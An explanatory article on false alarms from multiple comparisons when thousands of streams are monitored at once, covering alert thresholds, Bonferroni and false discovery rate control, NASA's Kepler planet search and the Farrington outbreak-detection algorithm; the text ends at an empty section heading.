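# False alarms from multiple comparisons when monitoring thousands of metrics at once

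## How thousands of separate thresholds add up to constant false alarms

When people run many statistical tests on data in which nothing unusual has happened, some come out positive by chance, and the number of these false positives grows with the number of tests. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem and have studied it since the 1950s, mostly for experiments that end, such as a biologist's one-time comparison of a few thousand genes in two groups of patients. Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because the software runs thousands of tests at once and repeats them every minute, indefinitely.

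A *stream* is one quantity measured over time, such as a server's error rate or the weekly count of cases of one disease, and a *fleet* is all the streams that one system watches. A *test* is a single comparison of a stream's latest value with what would be normal for it. Most tests use a *threshold*, a value beyond which the software raises an alert. A *false alarm* is an alert on a stream in which nothing relevant has changed.

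Statisticians express the same comparison as a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. Choosing a threshold then means choosing a small number, α, and raising an alert whenever the p-value is α or less. If the p-values are accurate, α is also the *false positive rate*, the probability that one test on an unchanged stream raises an alert. Many monitoring tools don't calculate p-values. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that most anomaly detectors produce a raw score, and an engineer who picks a cut-off on that score by eye does not know what α is.

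### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 metrics. Every minute, the software checks each one and raises an alert if the value is more than three standard deviations above or below its average. The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter, and three is a customary limit in industrial quality control. If the noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, NIST, the US standards institute, puts the probability of a value beyond that limit at 0.00135 in one direction and 0.0027 in both, so α is 0.27%. Across the fleet, that produces an average of 10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a minute, or about 38,900 a day, when nothing is wrong.

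Running m tests on unchanged streams, each with false positive rate α, produces m × α false alarms on average. *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (Gordon, Glazko and colleagues, 2007) gives a short proof, which assigns each test a counter that equals 1 if the test raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Each counter averages α. The total number of false alarms is the sum of the counters, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The proof does not require the tests to be independent.

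The formula for the chance of at least one false alarm does assume that the tests are independent. One test raises no false alarm with probability 1 − α, and m independent tests raise none with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. With thresholds at three standard deviations, this is 24% for 100 metrics, passes 50% at 257, and reaches 93% for 1,000. For 10,000 metrics, the chance that a given minute passes without a false alarm is about two in a trillion.

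Real fleets are as large as this or larger. Clegg (2015), in *Signatures, Patterns & Trends*, counted more than 250,000 metrics at the online marketplace Etsy and called false alarms inevitable. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. One system alone had 59,607 alert rules. Over 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. These figures count all alerts, however, and chance explains only some of them. Yu and colleagues blame duplicate rules, nightly restarts that trip the same alerts, and thresholds so low that ordinary fluctuations cross them. The arithmetic above gives the number of false alarms that would remain if engineers fixed all these problems and set every threshold as intended.

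### The same arithmetic in time

People who run control charts usually think in terms of the *average run length*, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. For one stream with independent tests, it is 1/α tests. For limits at three standard deviations, *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives 1/0.0027, or one false alarm in about 370 data points. That is about fifteen days at one point an hour but about six hours at one point a minute, so even a single metric checked every minute produces nearly four false alarms a day.

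Suppose each detector were far better and raised only one false alarm a year, a rate that the owner of any one stream would be happy with. Across 10,000 independent streams, that would still be 10,000 false alarms a year, or one every 53 minutes on average.

For a fleet, the relevant run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm in any stream, as defined in *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017). Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, measure the false alarm rate of the whole system as one divided by this quantity, and note that it can be high even when every local rate is well controlled. Similarly, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that when a good single-stream detector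 is copied unaltered onto every stream, its guarantee applies to each stream separately but not to the resulting set of alerts. For 10,000 independent streams to run for a week on average without a false alarm, each has to average about 10,000 weeks, or 192 years, between false alarms.

### Four measures of error

Which of these numbers an operator should limit depends on what the alerts are for. Four measures are in common use.

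| Measure | Definition | Question it answers | Value for the 10,000 metrics at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false alarms | Average count of false alarms in a set of tests | How much needless work will the alerts create? | 27 a minute |
| Family-wise error rate | Probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests | Is it safe to take a drastic step on the strength of any single alert? | Practically 100% in any minute |
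| Average run length | Expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed | How long will a healthy fleet stay quiet? | One minute |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected share of alerts that are false, with zero for a set that has no alerts | Of the alerts now in the queue, how many are worth opening? | Depends on the number of real faults |

Gordon and colleagues credit the first two to the statistician John Tukey, who introduced them in 1953. The family-wise error rate never exceeds the expected number of false alarms, and when both are small they are almost the same. They diverge in a large fleet with loose thresholds, where the family-wise rate is just below 100% whether the system produces 27 false alarms a minute or 2,700, so it can't be used to distinguish a bad configuration from a much worse one.

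Unlike the other measures, the FDR takes true alerts into account. Twenty-seven false alarms are a minor nuisance among 270 real ones, but with only three real ones they make a queue that nobody will read. Hennhöfer and colleagues argue that the share of alerts that are false is often what an operator most wants to know, since it is roughly the fraction of investigation effort that is wasted. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for limiting the FDR. When no stream has changed, every alert is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate, which is awkward for monitoring.

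### Dividing the error among the tests

The oldest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the total number of false alarms that is tolerable, γ, by the number of tests, m, and uses the result as α for each test. The expected number of false alarms is then m × γ/m = γ. The proof above did not assume independence, so this holds however the streams are related, and the family-wise error rate also stays at or below γ.

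Many statisticians consider Bonferroni too cautious. Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the habit of setting γ at 0.05, as if even one false alarm were unacceptable. They suggest treating γ as the number of false alarms to allow, which can be greater than 1. This suits monitoring because an on-call team can usually say how many false alarms a week it will tolerate and has no reason to demand zero.

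Say the team accepts one false alarm a week. The 10,000 metrics undergo 10,000 × 1,440 × 7 = 100.8 million tests in a week, so α, the false alarm probability per test, has to be about 1 in 100 million. Under the normal distribution, that requires a threshold of about 5.7 standard deviations. Reducing α further raises the threshold only slightly, because the tail of the bell curve falls so steeply. Ten times as many metrics would need a threshold of about 6.1 standard deviations for the same weekly total. With the original 10,000 metrics, limiting the chance of any false alarm in a week to 5% would need about 6.2.

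Raising the threshold from 3 to 5.7 standard deviations, however, makes each test more likely to miss a real fault. Suppose a fault moves a metric by four standard deviations. At a threshold of 3, each minute's test has an 84% chance of catching the fault, so detection takes 1.2 minutes on average. At 5.7, the chance falls to about 4% and detection takes 24 minutes on average.

The figure of 5.7 also depends on two assumptions, and the assumption that noise is normally distributed is the weaker one. Clegg named non-normal distributions as one of the difficulties at Etsy. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation but somewhat fatter tails, following Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. At three standard deviations, the false positive rate rises from 0.27% to 1.2%, about four times as many false alarms. At 5.7 standard deviations, it rises about 70,000-fold, and the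 fleet expected to raise one false alarm a week raises about 10,000 a day. Correcting for a very large number of tests relies on the far tail of the noise distribution, where engineers have the least data.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to compute p-values by counting, without assuming a bell curve. They collect scores from a period of normal operation, add the new score, and use the share of scores in this combined set that are at least as large as the new one as the p-value. This p-value is valid for any shape of noise, as long as the new observation and the reference observations are interchangeable when nothing has changed. But with n reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a metric with one value a minute would need those same 192 years of history to reach 1 in 100 million.

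The other assumption is that each minute's test is independent of the others. Many systems violate it by smoothing the data. If the software averages the last hour and recomputes the average every minute, two successive tests share 59 of their 60 values, so a false alarm at 10:00 will probably still be there at 10:01. The expected number of minutes with a false alarm is unchanged, but they are grouped into fewer, longer episodes.

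### Clumps of false alarms

The same thing happens across streams, with larger effects. The metrics of one data centre rise and fall together because they share a network, databases and users. The expected count is still m × α, or 27 alarms a minute, but their distribution over the minutes changes.

If all 10,000 metrics were copies of one another, they would cross the threshold together in one minute out of 370 and trigger no alarms the rest of the time. The average would still be 27 false alarms a minute, but the chance of at least one in a given minute would drop from near certainty to 0.27%.

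In a milder case that is closer to practice, a shared influence such as total traffic affects every metric equally, so that any two metrics have a correlation of 0.4 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical up to scale). Half of all minutes now have about five false alarms or fewer, and about one minute in eleven has none. But in one minute out of 22, the shared influence is more than two standard deviations from its average, and roughly 125 or more metrics raise alerts together. In one minute out of 370, it is more than three standard deviations away, and about 770 or more metrics raise alerts. An engineer who tested the thresholds during a quiet hour would greatly underestimate their false alarm rate.

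Experiments with simulated and real data show the same pattern. Gordon and colleagues simulated tests on 1,255 genes, of which 125 really differed between two groups, and found that a correlation of 0.4 made the standard deviation of the number of findings about five times as large. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) generated batches of 10,000 datasets, each with 10,000 features and no real effects, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. When the features were correlated, more than 95% of the datasets gave no findings, as the procedure guarantees. In the rest, as many as 20% of the features were sometimes false findings. The number of false findings varied more than it did with independent features at every value of α they tried, and also with the Bonferroni correction.

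Kanduri and colleagues warn biologists that hundreds of findings can all be false. The warning also applies to operations. If the streams share a common influence, several hundred alerts in the same minute may amount to little more than one observation repeated several hundred times, which is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears.

The number of tests that are correlated with each other matters as much as how strong the correlation is. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, simulated 22,283 tests at a time, a tenth of them with a real effect. When strong correlations were confined to blocks of 100 tests, the share of findings that were false stayed near its target, presumably because chance clusters of false findings in more than 200 separate blocks average out. Strong correlations across the whole set produced severe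 bursts, with few false findings most of the time and occasionally a great many. This suggests that bursts of false alarms are less of a concern with a rack of servers whose metrics move together than with a network that the entire fleet depends on.

Clarke and Hall (2009) proved in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* that, under short-range dependence of the kind smoothing creates, the clumps disappear as the threshold rises if the noise is light-tailed, such as normal noise. A very high value then requires several moderate disturbances to line up, and they no longer do by the next few tests. With heavy-tailed noise, a single enormous disturbance can carry several neighbouring tests over the threshold, so the clumps remain however high the threshold. The result for light-tailed noise describes a limit, and an hourly average recomputed every minute is still far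 from that limit at six standard deviations.

### Why most alerts can be false even with a good detector

So far nothing has been wrong with the fleet. When there are real faults to find, the share of alerts that are true, called the *precision*, depends heavily on how rare those faults are. The *base rate* is the share of tested cases in which there is something to find. Write π for the base rate and d for the probability that the detector catches a real case. Bayes' rule then gives

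precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

The numerator is the rate of true alerts and the denominator is the rate of all alerts. When π is tiny, 1 − π is nearly 1, so most alerts are false unless α is tiny as well.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the rule to a small computer installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion, so that d is 1, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of the alerts are true. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which most people would consider excellent for a test, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to 2%. Better detection cannot raise precision here, because d is already at its maximum. Citing studies of control rooms in power stations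 and paper mills, Axelsson thought that even if only half the alarms were false, that would be too many for most operators.

As a system becomes safer, a larger share of its alerts are false, even if the detector doesn't change. If intrusions at the installation fall from two a day to one, the precision of the detector with one false alarm a day falls from two-thirds to one half. Slimmon (2014) points out in *Car Alarms & Smoke Alarms & Monitoring* that as uptime improves, operations teams have to make their tests more specific to keep alerts as trustworthy as they were.

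Suppose the fleet of 10,000 metrics has ten real faults a day, each moving one metric by four standard deviations for one minute. The noise is normally distributed, as before.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a week | Faults caught a week, out of 70 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 272,000 | 59 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 6,400 | 35 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58 | 11 | 16% |
| 5.7 | 1 | 3 | 74% |

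No row of the table describes a good monitoring system. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the team must open about 4,600 alerts for each real fault. At 5.7, it can trust most alerts but misses 67 of 70 faults. The results in every row would improve if the faults were larger or lasted longer. For example, a one-minute fault that moved a metric by eight standard deviations would almost always cross even the highest threshold.

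## Kepler's search for planets and a threshold set by counting the tests

From 2009 to 2013, NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars every half hour to find planets around them. Each star's brightness is one stream, and the event to detect is a *transit*, the slight dimming when a planet passes between its star and the telescope. A planet the size of Earth blocks less than 0.01% of the light of a star like the Sun. Kepler's designers knew that searching for such faint signals in so many streams would raise false alarms, so before launch they calculated the threshold from the number of tests.

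### From 500 billion tests to seven standard deviations

A single transit of a small planet is hard to tell from noise, but transits recur at regular intervals. The search software therefore *folds* the data. It tries a *period* (the time between transits) and a *phase* (the time of the first transit), and adds up the evidence for dimming at the times when transits would have occurred. With n equally deep transits, the signal grows in proportion to n but the noise only in proportion to √n. Four transits of four standard deviations each therefore combine to 4 × 4/√4 = 8 standard deviations. With the wrong period or phase, the software mostly adds up noise.

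Nobody knows a planet's period or phase in advance, so the software has to try all the combinations, and each one is a test. NASA's *Transit Detection and Simulation*, a web page about the mission's design, estimates about 5 million independent tests per star for periods under two years, counting combinations that pick out nearly the same data as one test. For 100,000 stars, that makes about 500 billion tests.

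NASA wanted no more than one false alarm in the entire mission. With 5 × 10¹¹ tests, the Bonferroni correction then limits α to 2 × 10⁻¹². Only dimming matters, so the calculation uses one tail of the normal distribution, and noise exceeds 6.94 standard deviations with that probability. At NASA's rounded threshold of 7, the expected number of false alarms is 0.64. The search used 7.1 standard deviations. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* (Twicken, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) gives an α of 6.2 × 10⁻¹³ at that threshold and about 10¹² tests for roughly 200,000 stars, which again gives about 0.6 expected false alarms.

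NASA could also calculate the chance that the threshold would miss a real planet. A planet whose transits have a combined strength of 8 standard deviations exceeds a threshold of 7 in 84% of cases, because noise has to lower the total by more than one standard deviation for the search to miss it. At a true strength of 7 the chance of detection is 50%, and at 6.5 it is about 30%. A search of one star, with 5 million tests, would have needed a threshold of only 5.1, which would have given a planet with a strength of 7 a 97% chance of detection.

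In return, the strict threshold was supposed to make the results informative even if Earth-like planets turned out to be rare. Astronomers could then trust the few detections they had, or conclude something from having none. This assumed that the noise was normally distributed, and NASA had some evidence that it would be, since the noise in a laboratory demonstration of the technology had fit a normal distribution well.

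### Why the search returned over 100,000 detections

*χ2 Discriminators for Transiting Planet Detection in Kepler Data* (Seader, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2013) reports that the search of three years of data produced over 100,000 detections at a threshold of 7.1 standard deviations, many of them false. One trial allowed a single detection per star and excluded stars with a known planet candidate. Of the remaining 189,303 stars, 86,737 crossed the threshold. A few of these may have had undiscovered planets, but the calculation had predicted less than one false alarm.

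The problem was the noise in space, which had a much fatter tail than the bell curve, and not the number of tests. Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) list several causes in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog*, including temperature changes that shifted the telescope's focus, solar flares, and cosmic rays that abruptly made a pixel less sensitive.

Folding does not average such disturbances away when there are few transits. A sum of many values tends towards the bell curve even if the individual values don't follow it, but a planet with a one-year orbit transits only about four times in four years, and the search accepted as few as three transits. If a cosmic ray causes a drop of 12.3 standard deviations at one of three assumed transit times and nothing happens at the other two, the combined value is 12.3/√3 = 7.1, enough for a detection. The same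 drop is also part of a great many combinations of period and phase, so it has many chances to line up with smaller disturbances.

Many disturbances also affected large numbers of stars in the same way. Kepler turned by 90 degrees about every three months to keep its solar panels facing the Sun, so each star's image moved to a different detector and returned to the original one a year later. Some detectors had drifting bands of electronic noise. A star whose image fell on such a detector once a year could seem to dim once a year, like a star with a planet in an Earth-like orbit. Detections peaked at a period of 372 days, the time Kepler took to orbit the Sun. Smaller peaks appeared at 0.57 and 12.45 days because light from two bright variable stars had contaminated the measurements of others. As with correlated metrics in a data centre, one cause produced many false alarms, and they were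 most common among the orbits that the mission most wanted to study.

### Checking whether the transits agree with each other

The Kepler team added further checks after the threshold, as Meta does for its software alerts. The second check refits the supposed transits with less weight on outlying data points and requires the dimming to remain significant. This removes many detections that depend on a single glitch.

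The third cut is a *chi-square test*, adapted from a method that the physicist Bruce Allen had developed for gravitational-wave searches. It uses the fact that a planet should block about the same amount of light each time. Let Z be the combined signal from P transits, zⱼ the contribution of transit j, and qⱼ the share of the total that this transit should contribute. For three transits with equal noise, each share is one third. The test statistic is

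χ² = Σ (zⱼ − qⱼZ)² / qⱼ.

If the noise is normally distributed and the assumed transit shape is right, χ² averages P − 1 whether or not there is a planet. A much larger value therefore suggests that the noise was not normally distributed, and the test does not reject a planet just because its signal is strong.

In a demonstration, Seader and colleagues added three identical dips to simulated noise. The dips' contributions were 9.33, 9.03 and 9.32, and χ² was only 0.12. When they halved the depth of the third dip, the contributions became 8.80, 8.50 and 4.30. An even split would have been 7.2 each, so χ² rose to 38, which well-behaved noise exceeds about five times in a billion. The combined strength was still 16.3 standard deviations, more than twice the threshold. The software divides this strength by √(χ²/(P − 1)) and requires a result of at least 7.0. The signal failed because its result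 was 3.7.

Seader and colleagues measured each cut on the stars without a known candidate and on 2,211 stars with well-established ones:

| After this cut | Stars with a false alarm, out of 189,303 | Share of these stars | Known candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 7.1 standard deviations | 86,737 | 45.8% | 99.4% |
| Fit with less weight on outliers | 40,880 | 21.6% | 98.8% |
| Two versions of the chi-square test | 7,133 | 3.8% | 97% |

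The extra cuts removed 92% of the false alarms and lost between 2% and 3% of the known candidates. In a second trial, when a strong signal failed, the software could examine weaker signals on the same star, up to 1,000 in all. The chi-square tests reduced the false alarms from 55,233 to 10,694, and 96% of the known candidates passed all the cuts.

The tests are weakest when there are only three or four transits, which is also when false alarms are most common. There is little to compare, and a few glitches of similar size can pass for a planet. With ten transits, one bad transit hardly affects the result, which Seader and colleagues considered acceptable because the other nine would still be good evidence.

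### The final search

The team's last search of all four years of data, in 2015 and 2016, covered 198,709 stars. Twicken and colleagues report that 68,004 stars crossed the threshold of 7.1, down from 126,153 in the previous search. They attribute the drop mainly to a better noise model, which treated each three-month stretch separately because a star's noise could change abruptly when the star moved to another detector. The second cut left 24,691 stars, and the chi-square tests left 17,230. Further searches of these stars found 16,802 more signals, for a total of 34,032.

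Most of these were false, as the team had expected. In the previous search, the team had used each star's own noise to estimate the threshold that would make a false alarm as improbable as the original calculation assumed. This adjustment eliminated many long-period false alarms but also made the search less sensitive to long-period planets. Other astronomers urged the team to favour *completeness*, the share of real planets that a search finds, and the team switched the adjustment off.

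The final search recovered 3,394 of 3,402 well-established candidates, or 99.8%, compared with 95.0% of a smaller set in the previous search. Of the eight it missed, one reached only 7.04 standard deviations, six failed the chi-square tests, and the software ran out of time on the eighth. But the team had chosen these candidates partly because earlier searches had detected them at more than 9 standard deviations, so the 99.8% recovery rate is weak evidence of how well the search finds planets close to the threshold.

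### Searching the data with the planets removed

Thompson and colleagues discarded 1,498 signals caused by a software bug and ran the rest through the Robovetter, a program that applies dozens of further tests to each signal. It accepted 4,034 as planet candidates. The team also wanted to know the catalogue's *reliability*, which is its precision when only false alarms from noise count as errors. Eclipsing pairs of stars can also imitate a planet, but astronomers assess that possibility separately.

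The team could not get the answer from the bell curve, so they ran the same software on data that contained no detectable planets but kept Kepler's real noise. They made this data in two ways.

The first was to turn the brightness measurements upside down. A transit then becomes a brightening, which the search ignores, while noise that goes up as often as down produces about as many false dips as before. The second was to scramble the data by putting the years in reverse order, from fourth to first, so that real transits with long periods no longer recurred at regular intervals. The order within each year stayed the same, which preserved the shape of individual disturbances and the season in which they occurred.

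The team then removed stars with known candidates or eclipsing pairs. An inverted eclipse, for example, has edges that look like dips, but nothing like them occurs in the real data. The Robovetter rejects them easily, so keeping them would have overstated its performance. The removal left 14,953 false alarms from the inverted data and 13,782 from the scrambled data.

The calculation starts with the Robovetter's *effectiveness*, E, the share of these simulated false alarms that it rejects. Suppose that it rejects R of the real signals and accepts A. If it catches the same share of false alarms in the real data, the total number of false alarms there is R/E, and R/E − R of them must be among the accepted signals. Hence

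reliability = 1 − (R/E − R)/A.

In *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection*, Mullally, Thompson and colleagues (2018) examined the 3,341 signals in the real data with periods of 200 to 500 days and strengths below 10 standard deviations. The Robovetter rejected 3,274 and accepted 67. It rejected 98.3% of simulated false alarms of this kind, so the real data should have contained about 3,330 false alarms, of which it accepted about 56. That leaves 11 genuine signals among the 67 accepted, a reliability of 16%. Most of the accepted signals were false because false alarms outnumbered genuine signals by about 300 to 1 before vetting.

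Reliability was much better for periods under 100 days, where Thompson and colleagues put it above 98%. They also measured completeness by injecting artificial transits into the data. The Robovetter accepted over 85% of the injected short-period transits that the search had detected. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around stars broadly like the Sun, completeness was 76.7% and reliability 50.5%. These figures apply only to this version of the software. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) notes that completeness varied considerably between versions.

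### What this measurement adds to the theory

The calculation before launch required the number of independent tests and the exact shape of the noise's tail, and it covered only the first threshold. A search of planet-free data requires neither, because the real noise passes through every stage of the software. It can also reveal unexpected false alarms. When Burke, Mullally and colleagues (2019) examined one inverted and three scrambled datasets for *Re-evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets from Kepler*, they found false alarms with nearly 50 apparent transits. They had thought it extremely unlikely that so many disturbances would line up by chance. The probable cause was variation in the stars.

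The method requires the simulated false alarms to be of the same kinds, in about the same proportions, as the real ones, and neither dataset achieves this alone. A cosmic ray hit causes a sudden drop and a slow recovery, which no longer looks like a transit when inverted. Scrambling preserves such hits but makes it less likely that the drifting noise bands line up at exactly one year. Thompson and colleagues therefore combined the two sets. The mixture resembled the real false alarms fairly well, although the share that failed a particular test sometimes differed by as much as 40%. They could not say how much error this mismatch added to their reliability estimate.

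Another concern is that the team used the inverted data and the first scrambled dataset both to help set the Robovetter's thresholds and to measure its effectiveness. In the sample that Burke and colleagues studied, 6 false alarms from the first scrambled dataset passed all the tests, compared with 11 and 18 from the two scrambled datasets that came later. This may mean the thresholds fitted the first dataset too closely. But 16 false alarms from the inverted data also passed, even though the team had used that data for tuning too, and with such small numbers some of the difference could be chance.

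### The dispute over Kepler-452b

In 2015, Jon Jenkins and colleagues announced Kepler-452b, a planet about 1.6 times as wide as Earth, with an orbit of about a year around a star similar to the Sun. They were 99.76% confident that it was a planet, and astronomers generally require 99% to call a candidate confirmed. But their analysis compared only two explanations, a planet and a pair of eclipsing stars, and left out the possibility that the signal was noise.

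Mullally and colleagues argued that this possibility was too likely to ignore. Kepler-452b belongs to the group of weak, long-period signals whose reliability they had estimated at 16%, with an uncertainty of 11 percentage points. They printed its individual transits next to those of a false alarm from the inverted data, and even an expert could not easily tell them apart. An earlier search had also failed to detect it, although Kepler had already observed all four transits.

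The evidence for the planet looks stronger when the comparison is narrower. Among quieter stars of roughly the Sun's type, Mullally and colleagues found a reliability of about 50%, which rose to 54% when they left out the worst periods, from 360 to 380 days. The Robovetter scores each signal by how often it still passes when the program slightly varies the measurements. Among signals around these stars that scored at least as high as Kepler-452b, reliability was 92%. But that group had only nine candidates, and one more or one fewer simulated false alarm would have changed the result by eight percentage points.

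The estimates for the same signal range from 16% to 92%, depending on which other signals it is grouped with. A broad group includes many signals noisier than Kepler-452b, while a narrow one has too few cases to establish 99%. Such a measurement can show that a list is mostly sound or mostly false, but it is much less informative about a single weak entry.

Burke and colleagues avoided sharp group boundaries by estimating how the density of false alarms and candidates varied with signal strength and number of transits. At Kepler-452b's values, they found 0.86 false alarms for every planet, which makes the probability of a planet about 54%. They agreed that Kepler-452b was no longer confirmed, but wrote that the odds still favoured a planet. They also called the 99% standard arbitrary and thought that less certain candidates could be useful for some research. The 54% figure is probably somewhat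 too high, because they inspected the simulated false alarms by eye and removed nine unconvincing ones, but didn't do the same for the real candidates.

More broadly, Burke and colleagues set new thresholds based on measured false alarms. To keep the probability of a false alarm below 1% for a star with one candidate, a signal with fewer than ten transits needs a strength of about 9 standard deviations, and one with 10 to 60 transits needs about 8. These limits depend on the software. Between the last two versions, the strength of the same signal shifted by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, with a typical variation of 0.8 around that average. To allow for such changes, they recommended raising the thresholds to 10.5 and 9.5.

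Mullally and colleagues argued that a planet like Kepler-452b should not count as confirmed without an independent observation. Burke and colleagues thought that a better understanding of what causes Kepler's false alarms might also settle such cases, but they considered new observations with the Hubble Space Telescope the most viable option. They expected Hubble to measure each transit with about twice Kepler's signal-to-noise ratio. Hubble also would not share Kepler's instrument faults. Astronomers would run a handful of tests instead of a trillion, because they now know the period and phase and can predict the time of the next transit with an uncertainty of about six hours. If Hubble's noise is close to normal, a dip of three standard deviations at the predicted time would reduce the probability of a false alarm from 46% to below 1%.

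## Outbreak detection in England and Wales and the ranking of thousands of weekly series

Kepler's designers calculated their threshold from the number of tests. The public health service of England and Wales has had a similar problem every week since the early 1990s, when it began searching laboratory reports automatically for outbreaks of infectious disease. Its software instead applies a fairly loose threshold to each organism, ranks those that exceed it, and gives epidemiologists a list short enough to read.

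### A weekly scan of every reported organism

Hospital and specialist laboratories report the organisms they find in patients' samples to a central database. Every weekend, the software compares the past week's reports with those of earlier years. Each organism's weekly count is one stream, and the event to detect is an outbreak. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* (Enki, Noufaily and colleagues, 2013) describes the system as a second line of defence. Local investigators find many outbreaks, but they can overlook one that adds only a few cases in each of many places. The national count sometimes reveals such an outbreak, as it did with several types of salmonella between 2009 and 2012.

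From 1991 to mid-2011, the database received more than 9 million reports of 3,303 types of organism. *Chlamydia trachomatis* averaged 1,480 reports a week, while 637 organisms appeared in only one week. Mean weekly counts spanned six orders of magnitude, and half of the organisms never exceeded one case a week. Some, but not all, had strong seasonal peaks or long-term trends. Nobody could tune thousands of thresholds by hand, so one formula had to work for every organism.

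### The Farrington algorithm, with one organism as an example

*A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) published the formula that the service used for more than twenty years. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) sets out its steps. Suppose laboratories report 30 cases of an organism in week 30 of this year.

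1. **Baseline.** The algorithm takes the counts for weeks 27 to 33 of each of the past five years, 35 in all. Comparing like with like in this way adjusts for the season.

2. **Trend and expected count.** It fits a line to the logarithm of the expected count, so that the count can grow or shrink by a constant percentage. The original version keeps the trend only if it is statistically significant. Suppose there is none, and the expected count for this week, μ₀, is 10.

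3. **Overdispersion.** If cases occurred independently, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Real cases often come in clusters, so the algorithm estimates a factor φ, at least 1, by which the variance exceeds the mean. If φ is 2, the variance is 20 and the standard deviation about 4.5.

4. **Past outbreaks.** An old outbreak in the baseline would raise the expected count and help to hide a new one. The algorithm therefore reduces the weight of unusually high weeks and refits the model until the estimates settle. If a week's count is s standardised units above expectation, and s is greater than 1, the algorithm divides its weight by s². A past week with 40 cases has an s of about 5.2 and counts about 1/27 as much as an ordinary week.

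5. **Upper threshold.** The threshold is

   U = μ₀ × [1 + (2z/3) × √(φμ₀ + v) / μ₀]^(3/2).

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, and v is the variance of the estimate of μ₀. The usual α is 0.5%, so z is 2.58. With 35 equally weighted weeks, v is about 20/35 = 0.57, and U is 23.7.

6. **Exceedance score.** For a count of y₀, the score is

   X = (y₀ − μ₀) / (U − μ₀),

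   or (30 − 10)/(23.7 − 10) = 1.46. The software flags an organism when X is 1 or more, provided that it had at least five cases in the past four weeks. In this example, 24 cases would have been enough.

The fractional powers in the formula for U correct for skewness. Low counts can't fall far below their mean but can rise far above it, so a threshold based on the normal distribution would be too low. Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, explain that raising a Poisson count to the power 2/3 makes its distribution roughly symmetric. The algorithm sets the threshold on that scale and converts it back. For an organism with an expected count of 0.5 and no overdispersion, the uncorrected threshold would be 2.3, which counts exceed by chance in 1.4% of weeks. The corrected threshold is 3.2, which they exceed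 by chance in 0.2% of weeks. No threshold gives exactly 0.5%, because counts are whole numbers.

### A short list instead of a stricter threshold

With 3,303 tests, an α of 0.5% would produce an average of 16.5 false alarms a week if every organism were common enough to flag. The Bonferroni correction could reduce this to one by setting α at 1/3,303. In the example, that would raise the threshold from 23.7 to 29.1, so the software would still flag 30 cases but miss an outbreak that brought the count to 25.

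Unkel and colleagues mention this correction and control of the false discovery rate as the standard options for many series. The English system instead flags only as many organisms as epidemiologists can manage. In 2013 that was about 20 a week, listed in decreasing order of exceedance score. The argument for this practice is that an outbreak has to be confirmed before anyone can act on it, so the true delay in detection includes the time spent checking alerts.

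Enki and colleagues wrote in 2013 that ranking the organisms correctly is arguably more important than achieving the nominal error rates. If every score were 20% too high, reviewers would still see the same organisms at the top. But if only the scores of common organisms were too high, those organisms would push real outbreaks of rare ones down the list.

The exceedance score makes very different organisms comparable. If the organism with an expected count of 0.5 has five cases this week, its score is 1.65. If another organism has an expected count of 300, a φ of 5 and 420 cases this week, its score is only 1.12, even though it has 120 more cases than expected and the rare organism has 4.5 more.

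However, ranking series by score only approximately ranks them by improbability. Five cases of the rare organism and 476 cases of the common one both give a score of 1.65. If nothing has changed, the probability is about 17 in 100,000 for the rare organism and about 2 in 100,000 for the common one. The scores are equal despite the different probabilities because the formula fixes the scale at the threshold and then extends it in a straight line, while the tails of the two distributions fall at different rates. The software also calculates p-values, which would rank the common organism higher.

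### Moving real outbreaks by a year

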